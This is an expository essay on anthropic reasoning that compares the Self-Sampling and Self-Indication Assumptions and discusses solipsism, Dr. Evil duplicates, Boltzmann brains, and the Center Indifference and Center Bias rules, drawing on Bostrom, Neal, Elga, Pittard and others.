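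This seems to favor SIA, but SSA gives the same answer if all the runs take place in one world. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, explains why this matters with versions of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A sleeper wakes only on Monday in a short experiment, and on both Monday and Tuesday in a long one, where she forgets the first waking. If she knows she will go through both experiments, her credence that she is in the short one should be 1/3, because it contains one of the three wakings. If the experimenters have chosen just one and she has no idea which, Lacki thinks her credence should be 1/2, because she is then unsure what the world is like as well as where she is in it.

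A single toss of the machine's coin is like the second case. Counting the people in 1,000 runs therefore doesn't settle what to believe after one run, unless we already have a reason to treat people who might have existed the same way as people who do exist.

### When somebody observes everything

Bostrom found that the third answer threatens all of cosmology, though it may look like a mistake nobody would make. Many cosmologists think the universe is infinite, or at least far larger than the part we can see. Random processes in such a universe will occasionally produce very strange things. For example, a black hole gives off random particles as it evaporates, and there is a minute chance that they will form a human brain in any given state, including the state of seeming to read a thermometer. Given enough black holes, this will happen. Bostrom calls the results freak observers, which include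 the Boltzmann brains discussed in the next section.

In a big enough world, somebody makes every possible observation. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A rival theory that puts it at 3.1 degrees also implies that someone seems to measure 2.7. If the evidence is only that *someone* has observed 2.7, both theories predict it with certainty, so it supports neither. The same argument would make every other observation useless as evidence.

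Bostrom points out that this goes further than Descartes's worry that he might be deceived, because in a big world some people certainly are deceived, in every possible way. Assuming that our own observations are accurate wouldn't help either. If chance can produce a brain that seems to see a thermometer, it can also produce a real thermometer for the brain to look at, in an unusually cold or warm spot.

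He proposes describing the evidence as "*we* observe 2.7 degrees", which is more specific than "someone does", and using SSA to work out how probable that evidence is on each theory. If the temperature really is 2.7, nearly everyone who measures it properly gets 2.7. If it is 3.1, only a few freak or very unlucky observers do. A random observer is therefore much more likely to get 2.7 on the first theory, so the measurement counts as evidence again.

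In a smaller example of Bostrom's, God tosses a coin and makes three people. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. Someone would see a black beard either way, but two in three people do on heads and only one in three on tails, so your credence in heads should be 2/3. SIA gives the same answer, because the number of people is fixed.

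The remedy also explains when other people's illusions should make us doubt our own perceptions. Suppose a patient in a detox unit feels bugs crawling under his skin. If he knows that almost everyone in his situation is hallucinating, he should doubt that the bugs are real. Freak observers don't give an astronomer the same reason for doubt, because they are a tiny minority of those who share her observations.

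This reassurance doesn't extend to someone who perceives that no other mind exists. In a big world, everyone with that perception is wrong. The perception can be right only in a world with one mind, so the agent has to compare worlds with different populations, and SSA and SIA disagree about how to do that.

### Hair colour and rice pudding

Neal thinks both rules are unnecessary. His method is to condition on everything you remember, and to describe that evidence as "someone exists with exactly these memories". The extra detail makes a big difference between this description and the similar one that caused the problem above.

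He imagines that you have joined an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence is only that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects are about seven times as likely as one. That ratio can't be right. Being recruited should already make 20 subjects 20 times as likely as one, and your particular sequence shouldn't change that, because you had to get some sequence.

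You also know that the subject who got this sequence has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your tastes in food. The chance that any particular subject fits the whole description is tiny, so the chance that at least one does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. This gives the factor of 20 without any reasoning about which subject is you.

The same method works for the machine if it gives everyone different memories at random, with a chance *d* that a particular person gets yours. On heads, the chance that someone has your memories and perceives that nobody else was made is *d*. On tails, it is almost exactly 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × *d*, or 10*d*. The credence in tails is therefore 0.91, as with SIA, rather than the one half you get by leaving out nearly everything you know.

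But if the machine gave everyone *identical* memories, the method would again give one half, because someone with your memories would certainly have your perception if the coin landed heads, and almost certainly would if it landed tails. Neal accepts that his method stops working in a world large enough to contain your exact duplicates. He estimates that such a world would have to be larger than the observable universe by a factor with about 30 billion digits.

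Neal defends the idea that existing is evidence against being alone by asking what a friend with the same information would think. Suppose one theory allows planets like ours throughout the galaxy, while another allows them only in a special region containing a tenth of the stars. Suppose also that a few plasma beings live in every star, including the Sun, and that nobody can detect life around other stars or tell where in the galaxy the Sun is. When the Sun's inhabitants discover us, they should think the first theory ten times as likely as the second, because a random star is ten times as likely to have a planet like ours if the first theory is true.

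It would be odd for us to disagree with the star-beings after sharing all our evidence. SIA gives us the same ten-to-one odds as them, but SSA leaves us at even odds if the reference class contains only planet-dwellers. A defender of SSA can restore agreement by adding the star-beings to the class. But then what we should all believe about planets depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant.

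### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is also Bostrom's. He imagines physicists in the year 2100 who have narrowed their theories down to two, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the second theory a trillion times as likely to be true.

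If the experiment then favoured the first theory, she could say that somebody must have made a mistake, since experiments go wrong much more often than once in a trillion times. Lacki gives a similar example, in which you are immortal and a coin toss decides whether you wake once or a trillion times. Could you ever believe the experimenters if they told you that this was your only waking?

A hypothesis can posit any number of people. Suppose you assign a credence of one in a billion to the machine having secretly made 10²⁰ people, with the same miss rate as before. Under SIA, you multiply that credence by the 10¹⁵ people who would have your perception, which makes this possibility about two million times as likely as heads. You would conclude that you were one of 10²⁰ people, even though all you had seen was a screen showing nobody.

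Matthew Adelstein accepts the philosopher's reasoning. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein, 2024), he imagines a vast number of eggs. Either all of them hatch into people, or only a few million do. If you hatch, you should conclude that they probably all did, because your egg was much more likely to hatch in that case. The inference is clearest if everyone first spent a few seconds in the egg thinking about their chances. Adelstein argues that neither those few seconds nor the eggs themselves affect the inference, so existing is evidence of a large population even without them.

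The last step is the hardest to accept. An egg identifies a particular possible person before we know whether that person will exist. Without eggs, SSA's defenders can deny that there was ever a "you" waiting to find out whether you would exist. Adelstein fairly replies that this assumes SIA is false, but the egg example persuades only readers who already think of themselves as people who might never have existed.

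His better argument is that SSA is presumptuous too. If archaeologists found good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people much like us, a believer in SSA should reject it, because if those people had existed, we would be very unlikely to live so late. In another of Neal's examples, an asteroid is about to hit the opposite side of the Earth from South Georgia, where you are the only person. The shock wave will reach you last, so you know that you will be the last human to die. Under SSA, you are more likely to be the last human if fewer humans have ever lived, so you should start to suspect that somebody faked the population figures.

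SSA can also make an agent confident about how coins will land before anyone tosses them. Adam knows that he is the first human, and God tells him that he will have billions of descendants unless 20 coins all come up heads. Under SSA, his probability of being first is 1 if he has no descendants, but only one in 10 billion if there will be 10 billion people in all. This turns odds of about a million to 1 against 20 heads into about 9,500 to 1 in favour. Under SIA, a larger population makes Adam more likely to exist but less likely to be first, and these effects cancel. SIA can override the evidence about how many people already exist, but it doesn't make Adam expect 20 heads.

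Adelstein and Joe Carlsmith both defend SIA, but they say nobody should be completely sure of it. An agent who gave SIA and SSA equal credence and averaged their answers would be only 75% confident in the philosopher's favourite theory, and the experiment would be worth doing. Averaging the answers about the machine gives a credence of about 0.45 that your senses are wrong. But these results depend heavily on how the agent divides its credence between the two rules, and nobody has a well-supported way to do that.

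### Are you the only one in your reference class?

Under SSA, the machine's existence was not evidence either way about whether it was alone. Lacki argues that SSA leads to solipsism once you also consider who you are. If other people are real, there have been about 100 billion humans, and the chance that a random one is you is one in 100 billion, whereas if yours is the only mind, the chance is 100%.

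SSA therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by about 100 billion. If you start with a credence of one in a billion that only your mind exists, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour, and your credence rises to 0.99. The factor is even larger if you also treat yourself as a random *moment* of experience, as Bostrom has proposed elsewhere. Lacki counts a moment as 100 seconds and an average human life as ten years, since so many people have died in infancy. The odds that only your present moment exists are then multiplied by about 3 × 10¹⁷.

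The lonely woman would be in the same trouble, because SSA would tell her that seven billion real neighbours were extremely unlikely.

An obvious reply is that everybody is somebody in particular, so it isn't surprising that you are you. Lacki compares being you to being dealt a royal flush. Every hand is equally unlikely from a shuffled pack, but a royal flush is still good evidence that someone rigged the cards, because a cheat would pick that hand.

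However, we can suspect a cheat only because we know in advance which hand a cheat would want. Nothing about solipsism in general implies that the only mind would be yours. Lacki uses this to argue that even people who accept SSA need not become more confident in solipsism. "Only one mind exists" is a collection of hypotheses, one for each person whose mind it could be. If you divide your one-in-a-billion credence equally among 100 billion possible people, the version in which the mind is yours gets one 100-billionth of it. This cancels the factor that SSA adds, so your credence in solipsism stays at one in a billion.

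Whether existing counts against being alone depends on two choices. The table compares a world with one mind to a world with 100 billion.

| | Your prior is that *somebody* is the only mind | Your prior is that *you* are the only mind |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | No change | 100 billion to 1 for being alone |
| **SIA** | 100 billion to 1 against being alone | No change |

The first column seems the better place to start. For someone who hadn't yet learned who they were, one in a billion would be a strangely high credence that you in particular are the only mind. By symmetry, they should give the same credence to everyone else being the only mind, and the total would be 100.

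### A short address

The symmetry may fail if some people are easier to describe than others. In the undated essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Brian Tomasik objects that physics contains no sharp line between observers and everything else. He therefore tries treating a person as a random chunk of the physical universe instead of a random observer. This favours theories on which more of the universe resembles what you perceive, and the extreme case is a universe that contains only you.

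Tomasik first gives the same reply as Lacki. Suppose the credence that some chunk is the only mind is 0.1. If every chunk is equally likely to be that mind, the chance that it is you is as small as the chance that a random chunk of an ordinary universe is you. These chances cancel, so the credence in solipsism stays at 0.1.

Some people, however, think we should give more credence to simpler hypotheses. In a mathematical version of this view, the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. A program for solipsism could describe an ordinary universe, specify where you are in it, and discard the rest. Specifying your number in a list of all the chunks might take 300 bits, but an address, such as a certain galaxy, star, planet and date of birth, might take only 250. The solipsist's program can use the shorter address,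 while the ordinary universe hypothesis still treats you as a random draw from all the chunks, which counts against it as much as 300 extra bits would. With these invented figures, solipsism gains a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, less a little for the instruction to discard everything else.

This is a weaker threat than Lacki's. Tomasik isn't sure that a person's address can be shortened in this way, and a program also has to define words like "planet", which takes bits. In a 2015 update, he calls most of his earlier reasoning partly confused and proposes thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once, with no random draw. Still, the problem shows that a preference for simple theories doesn't automatically protect an agent from solipsism. Whether it does depends on whether the simplicity of the agent's own address counts in favour of being alone.

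### Infinitely many of you

Every calculation so far has assumed a finite number of observers, as Bostrom does for convenience. In an infinite universe, SSA has no definite proportions to use. Suppose infinitely many people perceive that they are alone on their planet, and that infinitely many of them are right and infinitely many are wrong. We could list them all with 99 who are right for every one who is wrong, or the reverse, so the proportion depends on the order in which we count. Even Center Indifference, which gives equal credence to being each observer in one world whose evidence matches yours, has a problem here, because equal shares among infinitely many people can't add up to one.

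Neal's method fails for a different reason. In an infinite universe with enough variety, someone with exactly your memories is certain to exist whatever else is true, so your memories no longer favour one theory over another. Neal suggests ignoring infinity for now, because he doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about our own region. That may be right for the temperature of space, but whether any other mind exists is a question about the whole universe.

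If tails made infinitely many people, SIA would turn any credence in tails above zero into certainty, because infinitely many of those people would wrongly perceive that they were alone, however low the miss rate. SIA also gives no way to tell which infinite world we are in, because doubling an infinite population doesn't make it larger. Tomasik notes that appealing to larger kinds of infinity doesn't help, since there is no largest one.

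Adelstein accepts the result. He thinks SIA gives us strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, and he notes that some philosophers already believe something like this for other reasons. David Lewis held that all possible worlds are real, and a perfectly good God might create everyone who could be created. But if a world with only one mind is possible, the person in it could follow the same argument. They would become certain that infinitely many other people exist, and nothing they saw could change their mind.

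## Can an agent believe evidence that it is an isolated brain?

An agent can know how many people exist without knowing which of them it is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battle station on the Moon when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil and put him in a replica of the battle station. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil and is reading the same letter. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

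Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil can't tell from his experience whether he is the original or the duplicate, so his credence that he is the duplicate should be one half. He could reason that he knows who he is and that the duplicate's troubles aren't his, but the duplicate also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, and could dismiss the letter for the same reason and be wrong.

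Elga argues that Dr. Evil should not simply trust his memories, and compares him to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, this is no evidence that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at either time.

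Under the general rule, Center Indifference, you divide your credence in a world equally among the observers there whose evidence matches yours. (A "center" is a particular person at a particular time.) Because the rule only compares observers within one world, you needn't think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person. You can think it unlikely that the actual world contains such a brain. The rule applies once you believe that your deceived duplicates exist. Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that a program is feeding them the experience of being a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats. If he thinks many of the brains share his exact experience, he should be confident that he is one of them.

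Elga is uneasy about one consequence, that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battle station with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own, each of which would suffer if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would suffer if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could answer with millions of his own.

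### Al and the coin

Elga also tries to derive the rule. While a man called Al is asleep, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate then wake up with the same experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 0.1, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
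2. If he found out that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 0.1, because the coin had nothing to do with who he is.
3. If he found out that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should again be 0.1.

Claim 2 implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as probable as "Al and heads", and claim 3 implies the same of "duplicate and tails". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since their credences sum to 0.9, each has a credence of 0.45. "Al and heads" has a ninth of that, or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "duplicate and heads". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05, or one half.

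Claim 3 is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga supposes that the researchers let Al wake up if the coin lands heads and the duplicate wake up if it lands tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes up is in the position claim 3 describes. Elga says this person has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake up with these experiences however it landed.

The philosopher Feraz Azhar and the physicists Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo think Elga's argument is circular. Suppose that Al, on waking after an ordinary duplication, would be 0.9 confident that he was Al. Then waking up when only one of the two can do so is evidence for heads, and should raise his credence in heads from 0.1 to 0.5. It stays at 0.1 only if he begins with a credence of one half that he is Al, which is what Elga set out to prove. They still accept indifference as a reasonable default,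 but they don't think Elga has shown that anyone must accept it.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the rule confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give every number on a fair wheel the same precise probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question of who Al is resembles the question about the attack. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same vague range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of giving each a half.

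This vagueness can also affect the probability that the coin landed heads. Suppose Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back, and you hear that he has won. Before you heard this, the probability that the die landed on two was one in six. Now it depends on how likely it is that the second horse won, and you know nothing about the horses. Al's 10% for heads becomes vague in the same way once he learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. If Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil doesn't have to assign a probability of one half to being Dr. Evil, but he still can't be certain of it.

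### Brains that form by chance

According to some cosmological models, you will eventually have real duplicates in the form of Boltzmann brains, isolated brains that form by chance in otherwise disordered space, with false memories and experiences. Pittard explains in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* why the models predict so many of them. Long after the stars have burned out, particles will still move at random and occasionally form a patch of order. Small patches are vastly more common than large ones, and a single brain needs a far smaller patch than a person who grows up on a planet and perceives it.

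Nearly all brains so far may have been ordinary. But if the universe lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains will outnumber ordinary ones, even among brains that go through exactly the same states as yours has in the last few seconds. The physicist Sean Carroll says the model that best fits current observations arguably has this result. The conclusion that these brains would share your experiences also depends on phenomenal internalism, the view that brains in the same internal state have the same experiences.

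A Boltzmann brain is alone in the sense that nobody else is nearby, though its universe contains an enormous number of other minds. It could still vividly experience sitting in a crowded café. The guard and the traveller worried about failing to notice someone, but this brain's mistake would be a false alarm, since it seems to see people who aren't there.

Call a universe in which most of the observers who share your experiences are Boltzmann brains a Boltzmann universe. The traditional sceptical argument runs as follows:

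1. Science appears to support the view that you live in a Boltzmann universe, so you should be very confident that you do.
2. If you live in a Boltzmann universe, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.
3. So you are probably a Boltzmann brain.
4. A Boltzmann brain's memories and perceptions are random, so you aren't justified in believing yours.

Step 2 comes from Center Indifference. If 999 of the 1,000 observers who share your experiences are Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are one should be 0.999. An externalist such as Williamson could reply that an ordinary person has better evidence than a Boltzmann brain, but Pittard and the philosophers he answers set that view aside.

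### Evidence that destroys itself

Your only reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain is what you seem to have learned from cosmologists. But if you are one, no cosmologist ever told you anything, and your memory of reading about the far future formed by chance a moment ago, along with everything else in your head. If you accept the conclusion, you lose your reason for accepting it. Carroll calls such a belief "cognitively unstable".

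This objection shows that you can't have good scientific grounds for thinking you are a Boltzmann brain, so steps 1 and 2 can't both be right. It doesn't prove that you aren't one, since a Boltzmann brain could form already thinking of this objection. Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2024) describes two answers. Carroll rejects step 1 and gives any model of a Boltzmann universe such a low prior that evidence can't make it credible. Sinan Dogramaci rejected step 2 in a 2020 paper. He was willing to accept that most experiences like his belong to Boltzmann brains without inferring that his own do.

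Ron Avni thinks that you should believe you are a Boltzmann brain even though the belief defeats your evidence. He assumes that if you are an ordinary observer, the science you remember should make you confident that you live in a Boltzmann universe. Suppose that confidence should be 0.9, and that 99% of the observers who match you in a Boltzmann universe are Boltzmann brains. Your credence that you are an ordinary observer *in* a Boltzmann universe must then be 0.9 times your credence that you are ordinary. Center Indifference limits this product to 0.01, so your credence that you are ordinary can't exceed about 0.011.

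Pittard rejects Avni's assumption, because even an ordinary observer could be wrong about what cosmologists have said.

### The wrong worry

Most replies to the traditional argument stop once they have shown that you needn't think you are a Boltzmann brain. Pittard thinks this leaves a more serious problem. Suppose you clearly remember learning that cosmologists agree that well-supported models predict a Boltzmann universe. Three possibilities remain:

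- *Boltzmann universe*: the prediction is true.
- *Misleading science*: cosmologists do agree that the models predict this, but the prediction is false.
- *Misleading appearances*: the prediction is false and cosmologists don't agree on any such thing, although you seem to remember that they do.

You can't accept that you live in a Boltzmann universe and keep trusting your memory, because Center Indifference implies that you are then almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. You also can't keep trusting your memory if you accept that appearances are misleading. If cosmologists never said the things you remember them saying, something has gone badly wrong. You might be hallucinating, having a very realistic dream, living in a deceptive simulation, or the victim of a vast conspiracy. It would be strange to believe this and still trust the rest of what you remember.

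Only misleading science allows you to keep your ordinary picture of the world. The models could contain an error, cosmologists could be wrong about what they predict, or phenomenal internalism could be false. But the stronger the evidence appears to be, the less likely it is that real cosmologists would have found it if the prediction were false. Pittard asks us to imagine evidence as strong as the evidence that there is more than one galaxy. His argument is then:

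1. You can rationally stay confident in your overall picture of the world only if you can rationally give misleading science a high credence.
2. You can't rationally give it a high credence.
3. So you can't rationally stay confident in your overall picture of the world.

Some invented numbers show how the balance could change. Suppose the chance that some deception or delusion would make you remember this consensus is one in a billion. At present, it wouldn't be very surprising if the best model were wrong about the distant future. If the chance of a mistaken consensus is one in 20, a mistaken consensus is 50 million times as probable as such a deception or delusion. But if the evidence became so good that that chance fell to one in a trillion, a deception or delusion would be 1,000 times as probable as a mistaken consensus.

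Pittard's argument doesn't imply that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain would need to acquire rich, coherent memories about cosmology purely by chance, while the hypothesis that your appearances are misleading includes every other way you could have acquired false memories. Pittard therefore thinks this broader hypothesis deserves much more credence than the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain. Adam Elga had already pointed out in 2025 that evidence could in principle make it likely that *some* sceptical scenario is true without making any particular one likely.

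This is also how Pittard answers Avni. An ordinary observer with false memories about cosmologists is more probable than a Boltzmann brain with your memories. By Center Indifference, that brain is more probable than an ordinary observer in a Boltzmann universe. So even if you were sure you were an ordinary observer, your memories of the science shouldn't convince you that you live in a Boltzmann universe.

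Some scenarios in which appearances mislead, such as a conspiracy, involve a deceiver. Overwhelming evidence that you are an isolated brain could therefore make it more likely that you are not alone.

### A hundred tails

One might reply that we are entitled to presume that no sceptical scenario is true, however good the evidence for a Boltzmann universe looks. Pittard thinks evidence can defeat this presumption. He imagines collecting 100 coins during the day from the dry cleaner's, couch cushions and public fountains. He then tosses each coin once in the woods, far from anyone, and all 100 land tails.

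The probability of 100 tails by chance is about 8 in 10³¹. Suppose that before the tosses, the probability that he was dreaming or that someone was manipulating his senses was one in a trillion, and that a dream or manipulation of this kind had a one in a million chance of including 100 tails. The sceptical explanation would then be about a trillion times as probable as chance. Pittard allows that somebody might have interfered with the coins without interfering with his mind, but finds this even more far-fetched than a dream. Readers who distrust other people more than their own senses may think interference with the coins is more likely.

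The philosopher David Wallace has argued that if we give sceptical scenarios low priors, we should never give much credence to the idea that appearances are misleading. Pittard replies that a low prior isn't enough, because the evidence may have been just as improbable on every other explanation. Ruling out misleading appearances in advance requires the much stronger claim that no evidence could ever overturn our trust in ourselves.

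Pittard's argument might also seem to undermine itself. If you are dreaming or deluded, perhaps you shouldn't trust the philosophical reasoning that led you to think so. He answers that many sceptical scenarios affect a person's senses or memory but not their reasoning. This is plausible for a simulation or a conspiracy, but less so for a dream.

Pittard agrees that the present evidence for a Boltzmann universe is too weak to seriously challenge anyone's beliefs. Cosmology is changing quickly, and some experts think the standard model needs rethinking. One can also reject the prediction without disputing the physics. Experience might depend on more than the internal state of a brain, or God might end the universe before Boltzmann brains have time to form. Anyone who finds these ideas more plausible than an elaborate deception can resist the argument even if the scientific evidence improves.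 For now, someone who reads that they are probably an isolated brain should doubt the cosmological model before their memory.

### A machine that counts brains

Pittard's argument depends on Center Indifference. Without it, you could believe that you live in a Boltzmann universe and remain confident that you are one of its few ordinary observers, as Dogramaci and Schoenfield recommended.

One argument starts from how probable your experiences would be if you were an ordinary observer and if you were a Boltzmann brain. An ordinary observer could have an enormous number of different experiences, but all would have to be reasonably coherent. A Boltzmann brain could have all of these and also "one unimaginably nightmarish jumble of incoherent sensations after another", so any particular coherent experience is less probable for a Boltzmann brain. If the odds that you are one start at 1 to 100,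 they would become even only if your experiences were 100 times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer. Your coherent experiences are less probable for a Boltzmann brain, so the odds fall.

Pittard can accept this, because he doesn't claim that you are a Boltzmann brain. But Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argued that Center Indifference has an absurd consequence. They said that even if you assume you are a perfectly reliable ordinary observer, Center Indifference prevents any evidence from making you more than 50% confident that the vast majority of brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. An ordinary observer should be able to observe that the vast majority are Boltzmann brains.

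Their derivation assumed that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence would be random. They thought such evidence couldn't make this hypothesis about brains with your evidence any more likely, so the hypothesis would stay improbable.

Pittard shows why this premise is false. Suppose that, among brains with orderly experiences, there are 1,000 ordinary observers for every Boltzmann brain. A machine takes a random sample of 1,000 of these brains and displays how many are Boltzmann brains, and you see it display "1,000". An ordinary observer with a reliable machine has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ chance of seeing this. But a Boltzmann brain that seems to see the machine is as likely to see 1,000 as any other number from 0 to 1,000. So the expected number of Boltzmann brains with this experience is about 10²⁹⁹⁴ times that of ordinary observers. Surprising evidence can therefore make it likely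 that most brains with *that evidence* are Boltzmann brains, even when Boltzmann brains are rare overall.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield have since changed their minds about these arguments. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues report in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that Pittard and another critic, Hughes, have convinced them. They now think two of the arguments rest on questionable assumptions and the third derives only the kind of sceptical result they already expected from Center Indifference, so none gives a new reason to reject the rule.

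### Trusting yourself but not everyone

Dogramaci and colleagues examine a rival rule, Center Bias, which gives you a lower prior for being a particular deceived observer than for being a particular undeceived one in the same world. A discount factor sets the size of the bias. If the factor is 0.1, your prior for being the undeceived observer is ten times your prior for being the deceived one.

A factor of 0.1 would do little to offset a large number of Boltzmann brains. If they outnumber ordinary observers with your experiences by 999 to 1, that factor would still leave the odds at about 100 to 1 that you are a Boltzmann brain. A factor of one in a million would reduce the odds to about 1 to 1,000. The more Boltzmann brains a model predicts, the more extreme the bias has to be to offset them.

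The case for Center Bias comes from the usual reasons for trusting oneself. Philosophers have suggested several reasons why you may assume, before looking at any evidence, that you are not massively deceived. Dogramaci and colleagues point out that these don't justify the same assumption about everyone else:

- You couldn't inquire into anything without trusting yourself, which is the idea behind Wright's entitlement. You can inquire perfectly well while believing that other people are deceived.
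- An argument that you are deceived undermines the reasoning you used to follow it. An argument that somebody else is deceived doesn't.
- You have practical reasons to believe that you are not deceived, but no corresponding reasons to believe it of others.
- It may be psychologically impossible to believe that you yourself are massively deceived. It is quite possible to believe it of other people.

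Under Center Indifference, you can be confident that you aren't deceived only if you are also confident that most of your duplicates aren't. So anyone who accepts the rule needs a reason to trust the group as a whole, and the usual arguments don't provide one.

Dogramaci and colleagues also describe a case in which engineers are close to perfecting a technology for putting people's brains in vats. Someone who combines Center Indifference with a firm presumption against being deceived may have to be very confident that the project will fail, or that humanity will end first, however well the work is going. This prediction seems odd because the person can reach it without looking at the engineers' results.

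### The green room

Center Bias has a drawback too, which Dogramaci and colleagues show with an example involving a fair coin. On Monday there is one person, in a green room. She dies that night, and then a machine tosses the coin. On Tuesday a second person comes into existence. If the coin landed tails, this person is also in a green room. If it landed heads, this person is in a white room lit with green light and is deceived about its colour. Nobody else ever exists.

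Suppose the discount factor is 0.1, and consider what prior you should give to each possibility about who you are:

- If it is Monday, nobody has tossed the coin yet, so heads and tails should be equally likely. Give each of these two possibilities a weight of 10.
- If the coin lands tails, the people on Monday and Tuesday are both undeceived and deserve equal weight. The person on Tuesday therefore also gets 10.
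- If the coin lands heads, the person on Tuesday is deceived and gets a weight of 1.

Heads has a total weight of 11 and tails has 20, so the prior for heads is 11/31, or about 0.35, even though the coin is fair. Center Indifference would have given all four possibilities the same weight, so the prior for heads would have been one half.

You could give heads and tails equal priors and divide each half among the people in that world. The Monday person then gets 10/11 of the credence for heads but only half of the credence for tails. If you learned that it was Monday, you would be 65% confident that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads.

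Dogramaci and colleagues avoid both results by allowing for the possibility that you never exist. If the coin lands heads, this possibility gets a weight of 9, which brings the total for heads to 20. The method is a biased version of the Self-Indication Assumption, and it makes your existence count as evidence for worlds with more undeceived people.

| How you assign the priors | Prior for heads | Credence in heads if you know only that you exist | Credence in heads if you know it is Monday |
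|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the future toss as fair | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Give heads and tails equal priors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Allow that you might never have existed | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The last row treats the coin as fair both before any evidence and on Monday. But it has the drawbacks of the Self-Indication Assumption, and it doesn't solve another problem with Center Bias.

Suppose your eyes are shut, and you know that the wall in front of you will look red when you open them. Your credence that it will look red only because of trick lighting is 0.01. If being fooled by the lighting counts as being deceived, then under Center Bias with a discount factor of 0.1, your credence in the trick falls to about 0.001 when you open your eyes, even though you see exactly what you expected. White argued that an experience can't make a trick less likely if the trick would certainly produce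 that experience. Under Center Bias it can, so you could become more confident that there was no trick just by deciding to look.

It is hard to define the discount so that it applies to Boltzmann brains and brains in vats but not to people whom trick lighting fools. Suppose you know that a wall is white and press a button that shines red light on it. The wall looks red, but you aren't fooled. If the discount applied to every inaccurate experience, it could make you confident that the wall was red. If it applied only to people whose rational beliefs were false, the definition would be circular, because the priors are supposed to determine which beliefs are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues have no solution, and they don't choose between bias and indifference.

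### White hats and clones

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo rejected Elga's proof of indifference but still think that cosmologists should use indifference. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026), they propose that you make predictions as if you were drawn at random from all the observers, in all the universes a theory allows, whose beliefs about themselves and their surroundings exactly match your own current beliefs.

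In their example, a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe with one observer in your state, who is about to have a heart attack. It gives 2/3 to a universe with two observers in your state, only one of whom is about to have a heart attack. In a list of 300 universes that follows these probabilities, 100 would be of the first kind and 200 of the second. Together, the 300 universes would contain 500 observers in your state, 300 of whom are about to have a heart attack, so your probability of having one is 0.6.

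This rule goes further than Center Indifference, because it also favours universes that contain more observers like you. Azhar and colleagues use it only to work out what a single theory predicts, so they think it avoids the presumptuous philosopher's mistake of favouring theories for having larger populations.

Their main argument is that indifference makes more people right. They borrow an example from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference wears a hat they can't see. Eighty percent of the hats are white, and everyone must bet £100 on the colour of their own. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% win. If they bet at random, about half win. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of the people who always bet on white would be ahead.

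Azhar and colleagues also argue that science needs the assumption, for much the same reason as Bostrom. If we could freely assume that we were the rare observers who get a misleading result, hardly any result would count against a theory of a very large universe. Like Carroll, they argue that we should reject theories in which Boltzmann brains predominate, and they use their approach to support this.

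Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that rationality requires you to divide your credence equally between duplicates, or in any other particular way. At most, it requires your credences to obey the laws of probability. She distinguishes this uncertainty from more familiar kinds. If you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, some physical process in your body determined when you woke, and your credences should reflect what you know about it. But once we have described Dr. Evil, his duplicate and everything that happened to them, no further process determines which of the two is *you*, so there is nothing for your credences to reflect.

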